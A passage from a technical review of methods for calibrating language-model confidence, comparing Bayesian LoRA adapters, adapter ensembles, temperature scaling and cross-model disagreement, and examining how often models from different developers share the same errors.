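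The results for the first two datasets in the table are from Qwen3-8B. The paper does not specify whether this was the base or the chat version, but it was probably the chat version, because its NLL on ARC-Challenge before fine-tuning was 0.95 at 91% accuracy. A calibrated model with that accuracy would score about 0.4 or lower. The third dataset, MathVerse, contains mathematics problems with diagrams, and its results are from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a chat model that accepts images. For all three datasets, the adapters were trained on labelled answers to the task.

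| Method | Winogrande small, ECE | Winogrande small, NLL | ARC-Challenge, ECE | ARC-Challenge, NLL | MathVerse, ECE | MathVerse, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 0.227 | 2.61 | 0.079 | 0.83 | 0.439 | 4.76 |
| Ten adapters | 0.198 | 1.80 | 0.065 | 0.64 | 0.222 | 1.85 |
| Dropout | 0.225 | 2.37 | 0.079 | 0.84 | 0.407 | 4.27 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.126 | 0.58 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.097 | 1.14 |
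| Laplace-LoRA | 0.189 | 0.61 | 0.429 | 0.85 | 0.069 | 1.11 |
| BLoB | 0.108 | 0.61 | 0.030 | 0.26 | 0.171 | 1.22 |
| ScalaBL | 0.125 | 0.65 | 0.036 | 0.26 | 0.153 | 1.07 |
| Training-free | 0.199 | 1.87 | 0.065 | 0.58 | 0.364 | 3.18 |

BLoB and ScalaBL had lower ECE and NLL than the ensemble of ten trained adapters on all three datasets. They limit overconfidence during training, while an ordinary ensemble averages members that are already overconfident. Training-free Bayesianization did no better than the trained ensemble on Winogrande and did worse on MathVerse. Samplawski and colleagues used the training data as the reference dataset for this method. An overfitted adapter has a very low NLL on those examples, so the tolerance may have allowed very little noise.

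Laplace-LoRA's results were erratic. On ARC-Challenge it answered 88% of questions correctly with an ECE of 0.429, which implies an average confidence of about 45%. It replaced mild overconfidence with severe underconfidence. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that small training sets led to poor estimates of F in a related experiment, and the same may have happened here. Laplace-LoRA also used much more memory than the other methods on large models, which conflicts with the small overhead that Yang and colleagues measured for fitting it.

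On MathVerse, fine-tuning one adapter raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3%, but raised NLL from 1.75 to 4.76. The ten-adapter ensemble reached 57.1% accuracy, but its NLL of 1.85 was still slightly worse than the base model's. Averaging reversed most of the increase in NLL from fine-tuning, but did not correct the base model's miscalibration.

The ensemble did much better in some other tests. With Qwen3-14B on the medium Winogrande set, ten adapters cut ECE from 0.139 to 0.044 and NLL from 1.10 to 0.36. For that model, the ensemble had the lowest NLL of any method on both this set and OpenbookQA.

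However, these comparisons between one adapter and ten may not isolate the effect of ensembling. On a task of matching plots to formulas, one adapter had an NLL of 0.092 and the ensemble had 0.132. Averaging probabilities cannot give a worse NLL than the members' mean NLL, so the ensemble's members must have been weaker, on average, than the baseline adapter. The same happened with both smaller image models. Samplawski and colleagues trained the ten adapters in parallel, and a difference in that procedure could have left them less closely fitted to the data. On small datasets, a looser fit would reduce overconfidence even without ensembling.

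### More data or more adapters

How much an ensemble helps depends heavily on the amount of labelled data. Samplawski and colleagues compared methods on Qwen3-8B using Winogrande's training sets, which differ in size but share the same test questions.

| Training examples | Accuracy, one adapter | ECE, one | ECE, ten | ECE, temperature | ECE, BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 71.7% | 0.264 | 0.252 | 0.132 | 0.126 |
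| 640 | 76.0% | 0.227 | 0.198 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| 2,558 | 81.3% | 0.170 | 0.119 | 0.103 | 0.066 |
| 10,234 | 85.9% | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.035 |

With 160 examples, the ten adapters together were barely better than a single adapter. They helped most with 2,558 examples, and with 10,234 there was little overconfidence to remove. Every run lasted 5,000 steps, so training passed over the smallest set 125 times and the largest about twice. Some of the improvement in the lower rows therefore comes from repeating the examples less, which a developer could also do by stopping training sooner.

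Temperature scaling had an advantage in this test because Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on about 30,000 labelled questions outside the training set. Fitting a temperature takes far fewer labels, and someone who had that many would do better to train on them. Increasing the training set from 640 to 10,234 examples improved a single adapter's accuracy by 10 points and brought its ECE well below the lowest that recalibration or ensembling achieved with 640.

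Yang and colleagues repeated their Llama 2 experiment with a fifth of the training data held back for validation, to compare Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling. Laplace-LoRA had lower ECE on five of six datasets, but its NLL was only 0.01 to 0.05 lower. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that a developer who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

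Ensembles might have a stronger advantage on questions unlike those in the validation set. In the original Llama 2 experiment, Yang and colleagues tested adapters trained on OpenbookQA on four groups of MMLU subjects. Average ECE was 0.36 with one adapter, 0.31 with an ensemble of three and 0.21 with Laplace-LoRA. That test did not include temperature scaling, but Lin and colleagues report results for it on the same subjects with a validation set. In their results, average ECE was 0.18 with temperature scaling, 0.17 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.19 with BLoB. Temperature scaling therefore did about as well on average as the Bayesian methods, though its results varied widely from run to run.

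Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to answer yes-or-no questions about medical scans and then added heavy noise to the test images. With a single adapter, the model still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and training-free Bayesianization all produced more uncertain predictions, but so did temperature scaling.

### Newer Bayesian adapters

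Researchers have continued to refine the distributions that adapters are sampled from. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) introduced BayesLoRA, which learns the adapter's rank and its uncertainty together. On Llama 2 7B with a similar number of trainable parameters, BayesLoRA was more accurate than BLoB on almost every task, but BLoB was better calibrated.

Bayesian-LoRA, by Lin and colleagues, makes both of the adapter's matrices, A and B, random. For each one, it learns a distribution over a smaller matrix, from which it generates the full-sized matrix. A normalizing flow, which is a learned, reversible transformation, allows the distribution to be non-Gaussian. Training takes about 23% longer than for an ordinary adapter.

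On the small Winogrande set, Bayesian-LoRA reduced Llama 2 7B's ECE from 0.308 to 0.049, compared with 0.094 for BLoB and 0.078 for Laplace-LoRA. But its NLL was 0.79, worse than BLoB's 0.63 and the 0.69 from assigning 50% to each option.

The comparison is also flawed, because some of the improvement may come from label smoothing instead of the random adapters. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct answer slightly below 100%, which directly discourages overconfidence. Lin and colleagues used it to train their own method, but their figures for one adapter, temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA are identical to those that Yang and colleagues had published.

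Their test on larger models is more relevant to chat assistants. They fine-tuned two models already trained for chat, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They computed ECE and NLL on the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

| Method | 14B, ECE | 14B, NLL | 14B, accuracy | 30B, ECE | 30B, NLL | 30B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
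| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.122 | 2.17 | 49.8% | 0.090 | 1.10 | 61.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.107 | 1.96 | 49.9% | 0.089 | 1.02 | 61.7% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.071 | 0.81 | 49.8% | 0.071 | 0.90 | 61.8% |
| BLoB | 0.084 | 1.21 | 47.2% | 0.072 | 0.99 | 60.4% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.058 | 0.51 | 51.1% | 0.063 | 0.72 | 61.9% |

Temperature scaling helped much less here than on multiple-choice questions. One possible reason is that it applies the same constant to every step of a long solution, including routine steps the model gets right and uncertain ones it gets wrong. Sampling can lower the model's confidence at some steps more than others. The table doesn't include an ensemble of separately trained adapters, so it doesn't show whether several ordinary training runs would have achieved the same gain.

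### Adapters and preference tuning

The starting models in these last experiments had already been trained with preference tuning or related reinforcement learning, but the new adapters learned from correct answers. None of the experiments above trained adapters with DPO or RLHF and then averaged their answers. The experiments mainly aim to reduce the overconfidence caused by overfitting a small labelled dataset.

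An ensemble of preference-tuned adapters would be easy to build in principle. A developer could run DPO several times from the same instruction-tuned model, with a different seed and data order for each adapter, and average the adapters' answer probabilities. An ensemble of reward models instead combines the scores used in training and still produces a single answering model.

Existing results suggest the effect would be modest, for two reasons. First, DPO and RLHF both penalise the tuned model for moving too far from its starting point. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a strong penalty of this kind made the adapters so similar that averaging them no longer helped. A weaker penalty would allow more variety, but it would also let each adapter become more overconfident. Second, if all the adapters learn from the same preference pairs, any bias in those pairs, such as a preference for confident-sounding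 answers, would remain in the average.

Training each adapter on different preference data might help more than using different seeds. If one group of annotators rewards confident guesses and another rewards admissions of doubt, adapters trained separately on each group's judgments could disagree where adapters trained on the combined data would not. But each adapter would have fewer examples to learn from, and repeated training on the small Winogrande sets quickly produced new overconfidence.

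A developer could fit a distribution over adapters to preference data and sample from it, much as with labelled answers, because DPO's loss is the negative log-likelihood of people's choices between pairs of answers. But the spread of that distribution would reflect uncertainty about which answer people prefer. If annotators consistently preferred a fluent false answer to a hesitant true one, more data would narrow the distribution around adapters that give the false answer with high confidence.

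## Combining models from different developers

Models from different developers have less in common than adapters trained on one model, so an ensemble of them is more likely to expose a confident mistake. But their outputs are harder to combine, because two models may word the same answer differently and split it into different tokens.

### What differs between model families

Each developer collects and filters its own training text, so one model may have learned a fact that another missed. But the collections overlap heavily because they all draw on the public web. *RAL2M* (2026) links this overlap to the marginal improvement that mixed ensembles often show over their strongest member.

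Developers also tune their models differently. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 with DPO, for example, while Google tuned Gemma 2 with RLHF, and each used its own preference data. The two models may therefore answer the same hard question differently, except where their annotators shared a bias.

The third difference is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. One tokenizer might keep "Canberra" as a single token while another splits it into "Can" and "berra". The second model's probability for "Can" also covers "Canada" and "Cancún", so averaging it with the first model's probability for "Canberra" would mix the probabilities of two different events. *LLMBoost* (2025) avoids the problem by combining models that share a tokenizer and architecture, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Both come from Meta, so the ensemble loses much of the variety that makes combining different models attractive.

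### Finding a shared set of answers

Models with different tokenizers can still assign probabilities to the same complete answers. For a yes-or-no question, a researcher computes each model's probabilities for the whole phrases "Answer is Yes" and "Answer is No", then rescales each model's pair to sum to one. Suppose one model gives the phrases probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.001 and 0.003. After rescaling, the first model gives "yes" 75% and the second gives it 25%, so the average is 50%. Averaging before rescaling would give "yes" 73%, only because the first model uses that phrasing more often.

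Multiple-choice questions and forecasts of yes-or-no events also give every model the same set of possible answers. If a model returns only text, the share of its samples that give each answer can replace that answer's probability. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) told three models to end their responses with a line in a fixed format, then extracted the letter or number from that line. Removing commas and units made "1,200 dollars" and "1200" count as the same answer.

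Open-ended questions have no fixed list of possible answers, so researchers compare the meanings of the models' answers, either by scoring how similar two answers are or by grouping answers that imply each other.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to measure how improbable the tokens in the first model's answer are. A high value suggests that the answer is wrong. The second model can split the text with its own tokenizer, so the two models don't need a shared list of tokens, but the method requires access to the second model's token probabilities.

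### Disagreement as an uncertainty score

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, keep one model's answer and use other models only to judge it. Let s(a, b) be the similarity of two answers, close to 1 if they mean the same thing. The method uses three quantities:

own inconsistency = 1 − average s between two answers from the chosen model

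total uncertainty = 1 − average s between the chosen model's answers and the other models' answers

extra gap = total uncertainty − own inconsistency

They treat a model's own inconsistency as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and the extra gap as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital every time, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to those of the other models. Its own inconsistency is 0, the extra gap is 0.7, and the total is 0.7. On another question, its answers have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.5 to the other models' answers. Its own inconsistency is 0.4, the gap is 0.1, and the total is 0.5. The first answer ranks as riskier by the total, although it would rank as safer by self-consistency alone.

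The main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5. The paper calls them instruction-tuned, but every developer except perhaps Mistral also used preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Each model served in turn as the chosen model on ten tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Self-consistency used ten answers from the chosen model, and the cross-model score also used ten, two from each of the five models. A separate program measured similarity by turning answers into vectors, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the answers against the reference solutions.

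The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Own inconsistency | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (short passages) | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| German–English translation | 0.742 | 0.867 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.603 | 0.707 |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 0.676 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.817 |
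| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.753 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.557 |

The largest gain, 0.15 on HotpotQA, is also among the best supported, because each model got between 29 and 42 of the 100 questions wrong. On CoQA and translation, each model made only three to nine mistakes, so a few questions could have changed the result.

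Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two preference-tuned commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Using the cross-model score instead of only repeating the question raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repeating the question was almost useless for detecting Claude's mistakes, and the cross-model score was still weak.

Drawing more samples from one model helped less than combining models. On TriviaQA, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 raised the average AUROC for own inconsistency only from 0.74 to 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. The 0.89 is hard to reconcile with the 0.817 in the table, which used twice as many answers, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The extra gap helped most where self-consistency fails. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest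 own inconsistency, it was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The paper describes these results as better calibration, but they concern only ranking. A total uncertainty of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of error, so a user who wants probabilities has to fit a conversion on labelled answers.

### Why one right answer matters

The method works best when correct answers resemble each other more than wrong ones do. If a sentence has one natural translation, models that translate it correctly will produce similar text, and models that get it wrong will probably make different mistakes. But a news article has many good summaries, so two models can write different ones without either being wrong.

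Hamidieh and colleagues found that models were more useful when they answered the same questions correctly. Across tasks, the AUROC of the extra gap had a correlation of +0.72 with how much the models' correct answers overlapped, and −0.72 with complementarity, which is how many more questions the models could answer if someone always picked the right model. When only one model answers correctly, the others' wrong answers make the right one look doubtful.

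On GSM8K, for example, Llama solved 69% of the problems, while the other models solved 35% to 61%. The AUROC was 0.727 for Llama's own inconsistency but only 0.626 for total uncertainty. The extra gap alone had an AUROC of 0.346, well below chance, so the other models tended to differ from Llama more when it was right. The mathematics answers also included written reasoning, which can differ even when the final number is the same. Comparing only the final numbers would remove this false disagreement.

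The gain on TruthfulQA is small for a similar reason, since many of its questions have several valid answers. The method would also miss a misconception that all the models share, which can happen even when the models come from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that some GPT and Claude models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

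### Selecting predictions that agree

An ensemble can also choose different members for each question. MUSE, which Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, designed for yes-or-no predictions, looks for a subset of predictions that don't disagree too much. It measures disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, this is

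JS(p, q) = ½ Σₖ p(k) ln[p(k)/m(k)] + ½ Σₖ q(k) ln[q(k)/m(k)]

It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when they don't overlap. The "greedy" version of MUSE works as follows:

1. Ask each model the question ten times and record the share of "yes" answers. Resample those answers to produce many slightly different estimates.
2. Sort the estimates by their distance from 50% and start with the most confident one.
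3. Add the next estimate and compute the average divergence of the subset's members from their mean.
4. Once the subset has reached a minimum size, stop before any estimate that would raise this average by more than a set tolerance.
5. Average the estimates in the subset.

Suppose the subset contains one estimate of 90% and the tolerance is 0.04. Adding an estimate of 80% would raise the average divergence to about 0.003, so MUSE can add it. An estimate of 30% would raise it to 0.055, so MUSE would stop and keep the 90% estimate. A "conservative" version also counts the entropy of each estimate and adds an estimate only if the combined uncertainty falls.

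This rule can make MUSE worse at correcting overconfidence, because it starts from the most confident estimates and can exclude differing ones that would lower the average.

Kruse and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B-it, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Gemma and Qwen2 are preference-tuned. DeepSeek made the fourth model by training a Qwen base model on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, so two of the four models come from the Qwen family. The table shows results for predicting whether a hospital patient would die before discharge. The single-model rows use resampled answers, and the MUSE row uses the greedy version with all four models.

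| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.527 | 0.146 | 0.141 |
| Gemma | 0.559 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2 | 0.593 | 0.033 | 0.102 |
| DeepSeek | 0.555 | 0.036 | 0.118 |
| Plain average | 0.595 | 0.023 | 0.102 |
| MUSE | 0.623 | 0.044 | 0.096 |

MUSE ranked patients slightly better and had the best Brier score, but the plain average had the lowest ECE. Two other tasks were to predict whether a patient would stay at least three days and at least seven days. The plain average again had lower ECE than MUSE, at 0.070 against 0.133 for three days and 0.033 against 0.364 for seven. However, both comparisons are unreliable, because the plain average's Brier scores on these tasks can't be right if it averaged the four models' listed predictions. Its score for three-day stays is 0.410, but an average can't score worse than the mean of its members' scores, which was 0.343. Its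 score for seven-day stays is 0.078, but it could not have been below 0.11 even if the models had disagreed as much as possible.

On TruthfulQA, where the task was to judge whether a proposed answer was true, the paper highlights a version of MUSE that used only DeepSeek and Qwen2. Its ECE was 0.382, compared with 0.573 for DeepSeek's token probabilities. But sampling DeepSeek repeatedly gave an ECE of 0.188, which is much better calibrated than the ensemble. Every Brier score on this task, including MUSE's 0.386, was worse than the 0.25 that results from always assigning a probability of 50%. The evidence therefore doesn't support the paper's general claim that MUSE improves calibration over single models and simple ensembles.

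### Collaborative Entropy and DiscoUQ

Collaborative Entropy compares different models by grouping their open-ended answers. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, tested it on chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They put all the models' answers into shared groups by meaning, so that each model has a probability distribution pᵢ over the same groups. With p̄ for the weighted average of those distributions, H for entropy and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the uncertainty of K models is

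(1/K) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

With equal weights, this equals the entropy of the average distribution. It is zero only if every model puts all its probability on the same group.

On 200 TriviaQA questions, Collaborative Entropy had an AUROC of 0.683 with Llama and Qwen, compared with 0.670 for the models' average entropy. Adding Mistral raised these to 0.772 and 0.687. But accuracy fell from 57.5% to 37.5%, so the AUROCs with and without Mistral are based on different sets of mistakes. When the system could decline its least certain answers, Collaborative Entropy did no better overall than average entropy. Sun and colleagues also warn that differences in verbosity or formatting can look like disagreement.

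*DiscoUQ* (Jiang, 2026) mostly uses one model. It gives five copies of the chat model Qwen3.5-27B different roles, such as devil's advocate and systematic verifier, which makes them a prompt ensemble. Its best-calibrated version had an average ECE of 0.036, compared with 0.084 when the share of votes was used as the confidence estimate. However, that version used a logistic regression fitted to labelled answers, with features such as the strength of the minority's argument, while the vote share was not fitted to labels.

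A smaller test did mix developers, replacing two of the five Qwen copies with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The members disagreed less often, on 49% of TruthfulQA questions instead of 54%, but their disagreements were more informative, with the AUROC of the vote count rising from 0.798 to 0.881. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, the AUROC rose from 0.647 to 0.675. Jiang reports no ECE for the mixed team, so its effect on overconfidence is unknown.

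### Choosing the members

An equal average works best when the members have similar ability. Suppose a strong model assigns the right option a probability of 90%, while two weaker models each assign it 20% and put the other 80% on the same wrong option. The equal average assigns the right option only 43%, so the ensemble gets the question wrong. Giving the strong model 60% of the weight and the others 20% each would raise the right option's probability to 62%.

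MUSE shows that choosing members by agreement doesn't prevent this kind of harm. On TruthfulQA, Mistral's resampled answers had an AUROC of 0.295, far worse than chance. Removing Mistral raised the AUROC of greedy MUSE from 0.576 to 0.695 but did not improve ECE. In predicting high blood lipids from medical records, the four models had AUROCs between 0.439 and 0.525, and combining them with MUSE gave an AUROC of 0.332, worse than any single member. Kruse and colleagues conclude that the method does poorly when weak models dominate the pool.

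The most accurate models may come from one company and make similar mistakes. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that choosing models by accuracy alone often produces a redundant team. Selecting for both accuracy and low error correlation improved the team's accuracy under all four combination methods tested.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and diversity with three methods of selecting models for an ensemble on MMLU. Ranking by accuracy alone added GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, early. A method that penalized similarity paired GPT-4.1, which was 85.0% accurate, with Llama 3.3 70B, at 77.2%. The best method added the model whose answers gave the most new information about the correct answer. It chose Qwen3-235B, at 82.2%, and all five models in its ensemble were at least 79% accurate.

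Diversity scores can mislead because weaker models disagree more. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined teams drawn from 20 to 30 models on three benchmarks. One common score, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the team's average error rate, so maximizing it would mostly select bad models. The share of questions that both models get wrong is a more useful measure. Among teams of similar accuracy, those with fewer shared errors tended to gain more from voting, though part of that link follows from the arithmetic of majority votes.

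With labelled data, a system can learn how much to trust each model. Kallem combined the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on four benchmarks. A majority vote was right 52.2% of the time, less than the 55.6% from using the best single model on each benchmark. A small network trained on the similarity of the answers, the models' confidence and their past accuracy was right 60.3% of the time. It also reduced overconfidence. Among answers given 80% to 90% confidence, about 65% of the best single model's were right, compared with 78% of the network's. The experiment used 1,000 TruthfulQA questions, but the benchmark has only 817, so some may have appeared in both the training and test data.

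A weak model can also improve uncertainty estimates without influencing the answer. Hamidieh and colleagues keep the chosen model's answer and use the other models only to adjust its uncertainty score. On TriviaQA, adding a single model less than half the size of Mistral 7B improved the detection of Mistral's mistakes, and larger auxiliary models helped more. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters also improved the scores for Qwen2.5-32B, which was much stronger than any of them. Adding random noise to copies of the chosen model helped less than using models from other developers. The largest improvement usually came from adding a third model.

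## Whether ensemble members share the same errors and overconfidence

Averaging lowers confidence only where ensemble members disagree, so it helps less when they make the same mistakes. Chat models often choose the same wrong answer, even when different companies built them. Much less is known about whether they are overconfident by the same amount, or how alike models would be if one developer tuned them all in the same way.

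### Shared mistakes and shared overconfidence

Ensemble members can be wrong on the same questions, give the same wrong answers, or be overconfident by the same amount. Only the last of these is shared miscalibration. When members make the same mistakes, disagreement between them can reveal less of that miscalibration.

Suppose two ensemble members answer questions with four options. Each is right 70% of the time but always assigns 90% probability to its chosen option, splitting the rest evenly among the others, so both are overconfident by 20 points. The cases in the table differ only in how the members' mistakes coincide. When the members choose different options, each of the two options gets an average probability of 46.7%, and the ensemble picks one of them at random.

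| The members' mistakes | Ensemble confidence | Ensemble accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 69% | 70% | −1 |
| Same questions, different wrong answers | 77% | 70% | 7 |
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 90% | 70% | 20 |

Averaging two equally overconfident members removes the overconfidence if their mistakes are independent, but removes none of it if their mistakes are identical. The middle row can't occur on questions with only two options, because two members that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

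Ensemble members can share every mistake without being overconfident. If two members were right on the same 70% of questions and always gave 70% confidence, each would be calibrated, and so would their average. A study of shared mistakes therefore shows how well an ensemble could detect overconfidence, but not whether its members are equally overconfident.

### How often wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. The last three rows of the table come from a regression that estimates how features of a model pair change this agreement rate.

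| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Effect of same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of same architecture | +7.6 points | not known |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

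Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than the developer. The regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. An ensemble of each company's best model therefore combines models that tend to make the same mistakes.

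Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the total.

The chance rate assumes that a model that answers incorrectly picks among the wrong options at random. Exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting, so even models with nothing in common would agree on wrong answers more often than the chance rate. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from shared training, but the ensemble stays confident in the wrong answer in either case.

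Kim and colleagues found similar correlations in a task without fixed options. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers compared a sample of these ratings with ratings they made themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The study didn't measure confidence. None of its three datasets isolates the effect of preference tuning either, since the leaderboards mix base and tuned models.

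Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, confirmed the link with accuracy using a different measure, CAPA. It starts from the chance that two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σₖ p₁(k)p₂(k)

CAPA compares this with the agreement expected from independent models that give the correct option the same average probability:

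CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A CAPA value of 0 means that models agree no more than they would if they were independent. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so question difficulty does not explain the trend.

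### When a majority vote fails

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, most of them chat models, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

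The researchers' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The vote beat the 15 models' average accuracy of 74.6% by almost ten points and would have ranked fifth among the individual models. It lost to the best model partly because the votes of the weakest models, with accuracies below 60%, counted as much as those of the strongest. The researchers also report no chance rate for the 87%, which could be inflated if it includes questions that only one or two models missed.

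Some of the hardest questions show how models from different developers can fail together. Several questions referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, and one concerned a court ruling from after the models' training data ended. On others, the correct option was "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a more concrete option. Every member lacked the same information or had the same tendency, so adding more of them to the ensemble would not have helped.

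*Odds Law* (2026) gives a precise condition for when shared errors make a majority vote wrong. S is everything the ensemble members have in common, and p(S) is the chance that any one member is right given S. If the members' remaining differences are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that p(S) is below one half as the number of members grows. For example, if each member is right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, a single member is right 76% of the time overall. A vote among very many members is right 90% of the time, but it gets every question in the harder tenth wrong, while a single member would get 40% of them right.

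In the worst published case, voting did not improve accuracy. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek make trading calls on the same stocks and dates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the errors had been independent. The 64.9% figure implies that a single model was right about 60% of the time, the same as the vote. Kohli likewise found that the panel of nine chat models did not meaningfully outperform its best member, and argues that reweighting the votes could not add information missing from them.

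Pairwise correlations between members' errors may not show how often the whole ensemble is wrong at once. For example, three members could each be wrong half the time, with four equally common patterns of error. If the patterns are that none is wrong or exactly two are, all three are never wrong together. If the patterns are that exactly one is wrong or all three are, they are wrong together a quarter of the time. The correlation between any two members' errors is zero in both cases. A developer who wants to know how often all members fail together has to count those failures directly.

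### Wrong on the same question with different answers

Results on calculation problems are more encouraging. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, gave five chat models 500 everyday problems in areas such as finance, health and physics, and checked their answers against those of Omni, an online calculator company. The models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 63%. The correlation between two models' correctness on the same problems ranged from 0.38 to 0.65.

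Five members with correlations in that range are equivalent to only 1.4 to 2.0 independent ones. But the correlations measure only whether models fail on the same questions, and models that do can still give different wrong answers. One problem asked for the balance of a $50,000 deposit after 18 months. Gemini and Grok gave the correct $53,892.27, while ChatGPT gave $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45. The three wrong answers all differed, so the correct answer was the only one that appeared twice.

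About two-thirds of the mistakes were arithmetic or rounding errors, which are likely to produce different numbers in different models. Another quarter came from a wrong formula or assumption. Disagreement would be less likely to reveal those mistakes, because two models that use the same wrong formula can arrive at the same wrong number. Herambourg and colleagues did not report how often the wrong answers matched, and they marked answers wrong for small differences in rounding. Their case for combining models is therefore plausible but untested. The subject scores give it some support. In biology and chemistry, Grok 4 got 61.4% of problems right and DeepSeek V3.2 got 10.5%, although the two were much closer in mathematics.

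### Choosing models that fail differently

A developer with no labelled data can't measure shared mistakes directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose estimating them from how models write. They collected responses to 100 open-ended chat prompts from 38 models by 20 providers, including GPT-5.6 and Grok. Their measure rests on file compression. If C(x) is the size of response x after compression, and xy is the two responses joined together, the distance between them is

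(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Two responses that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together have a distance of 0.42. If they shared less structure and compressed to 210 bytes together, the distance would be 0.92. The researchers then shuffled the bytes of each response and measured the distance again to find how much of the original distance came from length and choice of characters alone, and they removed that part.

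They tested whether the remaining distance predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. They calculated the baseline from the other models' wrong answers to account for wrong options that models commonly choose. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The effect was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22.

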